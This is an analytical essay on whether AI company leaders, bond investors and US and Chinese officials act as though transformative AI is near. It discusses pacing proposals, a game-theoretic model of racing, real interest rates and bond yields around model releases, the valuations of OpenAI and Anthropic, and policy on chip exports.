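In June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Decoder. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories state that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman, who had criticised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, said in July that AI might have to slow down, according to Inc. Russia.

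Amodei proposed three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

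Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released a new model on the same day. The Anthropic release shows that Amodei was not asking his company to give up current sales. It does not strictly contradict what he wrote, because he said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, he gives up little by calling for one.

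Amodei's proposal for a slowdown might help Anthropic, since slowing everyone down protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, similarly told the Associated Press that the largest companies were "creating a wall or a moat".

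Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. According to Tech Trenches, *Politico* reported in October on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have overridden some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei went much further, saying that officials should be able to block the training of unsafe models and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or Anthropic may have thought the weaker bill was the most Congress would pass. But a company's private lobbying is usually better evidence of what it wants than an essay by its chief executive.

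Anthropic was also cautious in its prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will keep its outside evaluators but considers the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry takes part. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

At the start of December the industry had no common limit. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators and was trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people an AI system can be, and wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But it did not propose a first limit, a way to enforce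 it or anyone to verify it, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### Why a believer might not slow down alone

Leaders reply that if one company slows down, another will build the same systems anyway. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

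Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if they both race or both slow down, but if only one races, it takes 80. A believer thinks a catastrophe would cost her company 400. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent if both companies race, 20 per cent if only one does, and 5 per cent if neither does. A doubter thinks the chance is zero in every case.

| The leader's choice | Believer, rival slows | Believer, rival races | Doubter, rival slows | Doubter, rival races |
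|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | −60 | 50 | 20 |
| Race | 0 | −50 | 80 | 50 |

If the rival races, the believer loses 60 by slowing down and 50 by racing, so she races too. If the rival slows down, she gains 30 by slowing down too and nothing by racing. She should therefore slow down if she thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the rival will. The doubter does better by racing in either case. When a company races against a rival that is determined to race, an observer cannot tell whether its leader is a believer or a doubter.

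This reply fails if the believer puts the harm from a catastrophe at 600 or more, instead of 400, because she would then have no reason to race even if her rival did. A leader who fears human extinction should probably put the harm far higher than that. To justify racing, she has to claim that slowing down on her own would hardly reduce the danger, or would even increase it. Amodei makes this kind of claim when he argues that a leading company has more influence to move others towards safer practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A leader could sincerely believe this, but a leader who simply wanted to win would say it too.

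The reply also does not justify a low safety budget. A company that finds a better way to control its models makes its own systems safer whether or not anyone else slows down, and it can publish the method for others to use.

### Which acts would separate believers from doubters

In the example, the believer loses 50 if both companies race and gains 30 if both slow down, so moving from a race to a slowdown is worth 80 to the believer. It is worth nothing to the doubter. But she would still sign an agreement that nobody could check, because she could keep racing in secret and gain 80 instead of 50. Endorsing a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of belief, and paying for inspections that would catch a leader's own company cheating is much better evidence.

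Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, even though METR (2026) had concluded in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR then reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as Tech Trenches points out. Leaders who doubted their stated timelines might also accept evaluators to reassure customers or head off stricter laws.

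OpenAI has agreed to publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn something from the figures. The figures will come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist has admitted that they are hard to compare between companies.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for companies to pause together when their models fail a safety test: voluntarily under public pressure, by collective agreement, under a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. OpenAI's November proposal resembles the collective agreement, while Amodei wants a legal requirement. A leader who doubts her own stated timeline can support any of these while they remain proposals. She would be much less willing to pay for the auditor or accept a binding rule, unless it hurt her competitors more than her own company.

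How companies use their research compute would be another test. IFP, a think tank, defines pacing as moving compute and staff from risky automated research to safety work or new uses of existing AI once the research passes a set threshold. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which would let outsiders see whether safety's share rises above 6 per cent as AI does more of the research.

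An earlier test comes in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei has said the company will wait longer if they are not. If a competitor released a stronger model that month and Anthropic still waited, the delay would be far more expensive than the one in November and much harder to explain as publicity.

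## Do financial markets and governments act as if transformative AI were near?

Bond investors do not appear to expect transformative AI soon, and neither do the officials who forecast the US economy. Both groups are useful to compare with AI leaders, although they know less about what is coming because they haven't seen the models that companies are still training. An investor who lends money to the US government for 30 years gains nothing by exaggerating AI and loses money by misjudging it.

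A lender can read everything Amodei and Altman predict. If he lends as though their forecasts are wrong, they haven't persuaded him. That is some evidence against the forecasts, but very little evidence that Amodei and Altman don't believe them, because the two men may know things he doesn't.

### Why the prospect of transformative AI should raise interest rates

In a January 2023 blog post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the *real interest rate*, the return on a loan after inflation, is the best indicator of investors' expectations.

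Suppose a woman can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to her for three reasons:

- She is impatient, so she values next year's spending slightly less, by a fraction ρ.
- AI or something else might kill everyone, with probability x, and then the money would be useless.
- If her spending grows by a fraction g, an extra dollar will matter less to her. It loses about γ × g of its value, where γ is her *risk aversion*.

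If she lends the dollar at a real rate r, she gets back 1 + r dollars. Each is worth (1 − ρ)(1 − x)(1 − γg) as much to her as a dollar today. She is indifferent between lending and spending when these two numbers multiply to 1, which for small values gives roughly:

r = ρ + x + γg

If most people are in her position, lenders will demand about this rate. Borrowers will pay it, because they also want to spend some of their future wealth now.

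Suppose that impatience is 1 per cent a year, risk aversion is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. If people expect growth of 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate should be about 3 per cent. If they expect 10 per cent, the low end of what Amodei thinks AI may bring, it should be about 11 per cent. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30 per cent, a common benchmark for an AI-driven growth explosion, which takes the rate to about 31 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent would raise the rate from about 5 to about 21 per cent.

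A risk of extinction also raises the rate, but only slightly if the risk is moderate. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years works out to about 1 per cent a year, which adds about one percentage point to the rate.

Investors who are unsure about growth should demand a much lower real interest rate than these figures suggest. If AI makes everyone rich, a bond's payout will be worth little to its owner, so that possibility has little effect on what she will pay for the bond today. This table shows the real rate on a ten-year bond when investors see some chance of 10 per cent growth throughout the decade and otherwise expect 2 per cent.

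| Chance of a decade of 10% growth | Real rate, risk aversion of 1 | Real rate, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 10.4% |
| Certain | 11.1% | 22.2% |

A 20 per cent chance of an extraordinary boom therefore adds only one or two percentage points to interest rates. This makes it much easier to use rates to rule out that investors confidently expect rapid growth than to rule out that they see a modest chance of it.

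### What interest rates were in 2022

In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 per cent. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw little chance of explosive growth or extinction in the next 30 to 50 years and were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years.

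In their view, either investors were right and transformative AI was far off, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise. They estimated that in the second case, at least $1 trillion of profit could be made in US government bonds alone.

They also checked whether interest rates have predicted growth in the past, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. Based on this pattern, the US ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of about 2.6 per cent a year for the next decade. But each country has only 20 to 40 years of data, the ten-year periods overlap, and none of them includes a jump to anywhere near 10 per cent growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023),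 the academic version, adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar relationship.

Nobody can test the effect of extinction risk in the same way, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

The argument assumes that better-informed investors will bet enough to move prices. They may not be able to, because they might have to hold a losing position for years. Aschenbrenner's losses in July 2026 show how hard that can be.

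By June 2026 the paper allowed for more exceptions. It now points out that uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people save more when they are unsure what they will have to live on. According to the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, its appendix also lists models in which people expect AI to speed up growth and real rates stay flat or fall. In one, consumers do not look far ahead. In another, AI creates many new things to buy, so money remains valuable even to people who have a lot of it. But the central argument has not changed. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates.

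### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, such as government borrowing and the age of the population. A more direct test is whether rates move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) looks at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures the change in *yields*, the returns investors get from buying government bonds at the current price.

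Yields fell, by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the model early.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this pattern could be chance by measuring yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a pattern as strong as the real one would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 per cent, too high to rule out chance.

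They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier after 17 of the releases, which suggests that those models were better than people expected, and later after the other 13. The fall in yields was significant only for the 17.

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts, since faster progress should make investors expect more growth or more danger, and either should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how investors' beliefs would have to change for the simplest version of the theory to be true. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the expected yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases,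 those changes add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points.

Neither seems believable. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.9 percentage points only if it was at least 2.9 per cent before ChatGPT. But the 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7 per cent in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with such a large risk.

Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary government bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction and pointless if abundance were limitless, so a change in the chance of those outcomes cannot explain the difference. Investors may also have expected lower inflation.

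People have drawn opposite conclusions from falling yields. The 2025 version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted its abstract in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do "take seriously the possibility of transformative AI", because model releases move the prices of bonds that have nothing to do with AI companies. The later conclusion is more careful, but it shows only that investors think AI could matter to the whole economy, not when they expect that to happen.

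Around the same releases, the S&P 500 index and the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, moved much as they did around random dates. This is odd, because if investors had learned enough about AI to change what they would pay for a 20-year government bond, Nvidia's shares would probably have reacted too.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Caleb Maresca's explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who get rich from AI. In his 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets, while everyone else wants safe savings because they worry about losing their wages.

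A small perceived risk of hardship can greatly lower the real interest rate a saver will accept. The woman with an impatience of 1 per cent and a risk aversion of 1 would normally want a real rate of 3 per cent. If she sees a 2 per cent chance that she will have to halve her spending next year, she will accept about 0.9 per cent.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so even if only a small elite benefited from AI, its wish to spend early would push rates up. The dispute is therefore about whether the people who expect to gain from AI also trade enough government bonds to set the price. Maresca has built models that give opposite results. In his 2025 paper on saving, expecting transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent. Because changing the assumptions can reverse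 the result, low rates are much weaker evidence of long timelines than they seemed in 2023.

Bond yields could also fall, even if everyone expected to be better off, because the rich save most of what they gain. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that rising AI share prices increase the wealth of people who already save a great deal, and that some of their extra savings go into bonds.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI makes US government debt safer because faster growth would raise tax revenue and make default less likely. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with *credit default swaps*, contracts that insure a lender against default. If investors had come to think US debt was safer, this insurance should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell, which better government finances do not directly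 explain.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, forecasters have put the chance above 95 per cent since autumn 2023. That probability still rose slightly on average around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases.

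### Open models and the recent rise in rates

Nearly all the models in this research are closed, meaning customers can use them but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open ones. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by about ten around the open ones, so the average change across all 47 was roughly zero.

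A theory about the arrival of transformative AI gives no obvious reason for yields to move in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models, since the technology is much the same. Investors might think that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, or that companies will borrow more to run them. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, although his list of models and his period differ from Andrews and Farboodi's. He acknowledges that the release dates may have coincided with other events that moved yields, which is a real possibility with so few releases.

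Interest rates have risen since 2020, so investors might be coming round to the leaders' view. Economists try to filter out temporary movements by estimating the *natural rate*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once shocks to the economy had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used four daily estimates of this rate based on investors' trades. For each kind of news, they added up the changes in the estimates on the days around it, from the rate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

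| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and debt | +0.23 |
| Around 26 AI model releases | −0.28 |
| Around meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | −0.23 |

AI releases therefore do not explain the increase. Christensen and Rudebusch counted only three days for each of the 26 releases, which together cover 75 of more than 1,400 trading days. These short windows keep out most unrelated news but would miss anything investors learned gradually from company results, rumours or their own use of the models.

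A rise of 1.16 points is about what the earlier table gives for a 20 per cent chance of a decade of 10 per cent growth. Bond investors could therefore have become much more open to transformative AI since 2020 without anyone being able to prove it from interest rates. But if they shared Amodei's 90 per cent confidence in a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his view of its effect on growth, it is hard to see how long-term rates could have stayed this low, unless Maresca is right about who buys the bonds.

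### What the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic require

Investors seem far more excited about AI when they buy shares in the companies that make it. But a share price is harder to interpret than an interest rate, even for a company whose only business is AI, because faster growth raises both future profits and the return investors could get elsewhere. Suppose a share pays $1 a year, the payment grows by 2 per cent a year, and investors require a return of 7 per cent. The share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.02), or $20. If growth and the required return both rise by eight percentage points, it is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10), which is still $20.

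Peterson asks how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the prices investors paid for their shares in the spring of 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. He assumes that each company loses cash at first and later keeps a steady share of its revenue.

The main case for Anthropic assumes that investors want a return of 15 per cent a year and that by the tenth year the company keeps 25 per cent of its revenue as cash after all costs. Revenue of $1.47 trillion would then leave $367 billion. If that amount grew by 2 per cent a year for ever, the right to receive it would be worth about $2.9 trillion in the tenth year. At 15 per cent a year, a dollar in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so the $2.9 trillion is worth a little over $700 billion now, or about three quarters of the price. The cash from the first ten years makes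 up the rest.

The answer changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Return that investors require | Share of revenue kept as cash | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

Prices have risen since then. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Under the same method, that valuation would require about $2.3 trillion of revenue in the main case and $600 billion in the most favourable one.

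These sums are enormous for one company, but reaching them wouldn't require a country of geniuses. The two companies' requirements in the main case total $2.8 trillion, about a twentieth of what Amodei's geniuses would produce by Wachter and Wachter's calculation. The companies would also have until 2036 to reach that total, while Amodei expects the industry to earn trillions before 2030. At a required return of 15 per cent, cash is worth about 2.3 times as much if it arrives six years earlier. Investors who fully believed Amodei should therefore have been willing to pay much more, provided they thought Anthropic would keep a large share of the money.

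A share price, like an order for compute, is consistent with very different beliefs. An investor might pay $1 trillion for a company that was certain to be worth that much, or for one with a 10 per cent chance of being worth $10 trillion. Peterson says his calculation cannot establish what investors expected. Some investors also sell computing power to the companies they invest in, so they may profit even if the shares do badly.

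### AI shares as insurance

People may also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. An accountant who thinks AI might take her job could buy shares that would rise if it did. She might pay more than she expects to get back, as buyers of insurance usually do.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. If AI suddenly becomes far more productive, the economy's total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it falls by half, leaving the household with 25 per cent less to spend. With an assumed risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI stocks pay off in that situation, so even if the chance of it happening is only 1 per cent a year, in the model they cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks do.

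The model is more an illustration than a measurement. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and he warns in his preface that one of its results is wrong as stated. But the basic point does not depend on the details. High prices for AI shares may reflect a small chance of a frightening outcome, and people can buy the shares without expecting it to happen.

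The same fear would make people want safe bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Expensive AI shares and low interest rates are therefore consistent with many people thinking AI might make its owners rich at everyone else's expense, but also with investors expecting AI to be just an excellent business.

### What US officials expect from growth

Governments can see secret intelligence and ask AI companies for private briefings, so they may know more than bond investors do. They also act for many more reasons than bond investors do.

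In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would be built by January 2029. That same month, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget, projected in *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* that the US economy would grow by an average of about 1.6 per cent a year until 2055. At that rate, the economy would be 1.6 times as large after 30 years, compared with more than 17 times as large at 10 per cent a year.

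This is fairly good evidence of long timelines, since the office chooses its own growth forecast and has no AI products to sell. But it is weaker than it looks, because the office tries to give a middling forecast that both parties will accept. Its economists could think there was a 20 per cent chance of an AI boom and still publish 1.6 per cent. They must also assume that tax and spending laws won't change, so their warnings about debt reflect current law more than anyone's expectations. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year for a decade instead of 2 per cent, the same debt would be less than half as large relative to the economy.

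Officials at the Federal Reserve have begun to take AI into account, but they disagree about whether it should raise or lower interest rates. As Christensen and Rudebusch recount, Michael Barr, one of its governors, thinks AI will increase companies' demand for capital and has raised his estimate of the natural rate "modestly" because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs it, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, think AI will hold down prices and so allow lower rates. President Trump, who appointed both Warsh and Miran, has long wanted lower rates, so their argument is convenient, though it may also be sincere. These officials disagree about the effects of an ordinary, if large, gain in productivity. An official who expected growth of 10 per cent would have to change his estimates much more than Barr has.

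### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than any chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell there before, though it was not the company's best. AI leaders who expect transformative AI within a few years, Amodei above all, regard computing power as the United States' main advantage over China. A president who shared their timeline and their view of China would have little reason to give up part of that advantage for a share of Nvidia's sales.

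The decision probably reflects other priorities more than a belief in long timelines. Trump wanted a trade agreement with China, and supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, and help it catch up. Someone could accept that argument and still expect transformative AI by 2030, but only if they thought a few years of extra computing power would not determine who built it.

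Chinese officials have pressed companies to choose Chinese chips over some of Nvidia's, even though the Chinese chips are worse. This makes sense if the government expects a long competition and wants to be self-sufficient in ten years, but if it thought the next two years would be decisive, it should want every good chip it could buy. Of the actions considered in this section, this is probably the clearest sign of long timelines, although Beijing also fears that Washington could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips at any time.

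The United States has not been consistent either. Six months after Trump approved the chip sales, his Commerce Department briefly banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models. A single timeline does not easily explain both decisions. Different officials seem to have won the argument each time.

### The responses of autumn 2026

After AI agents attacked real companies in the summer, the US and Chinese governments began to treat advanced AI as a matter for heads of state. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

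Talks require little of either government, and a channel for reporting incidents is useful even if AI never gets much better than it is now. The talks are good evidence that both governments worry about current systems, but weak evidence that either expects transformative AI soon. China's choice of a plainer name suggests it may be less willing than Washington to talk about superintelligence at all.

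At home, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. It would be strange to leave safety to the companies' goodwill if he expected systems that could escape human control within two years, unless he feared falling behind China even more. The accord came three months after the ban on Anthropic's models, so the administration seems undecided.
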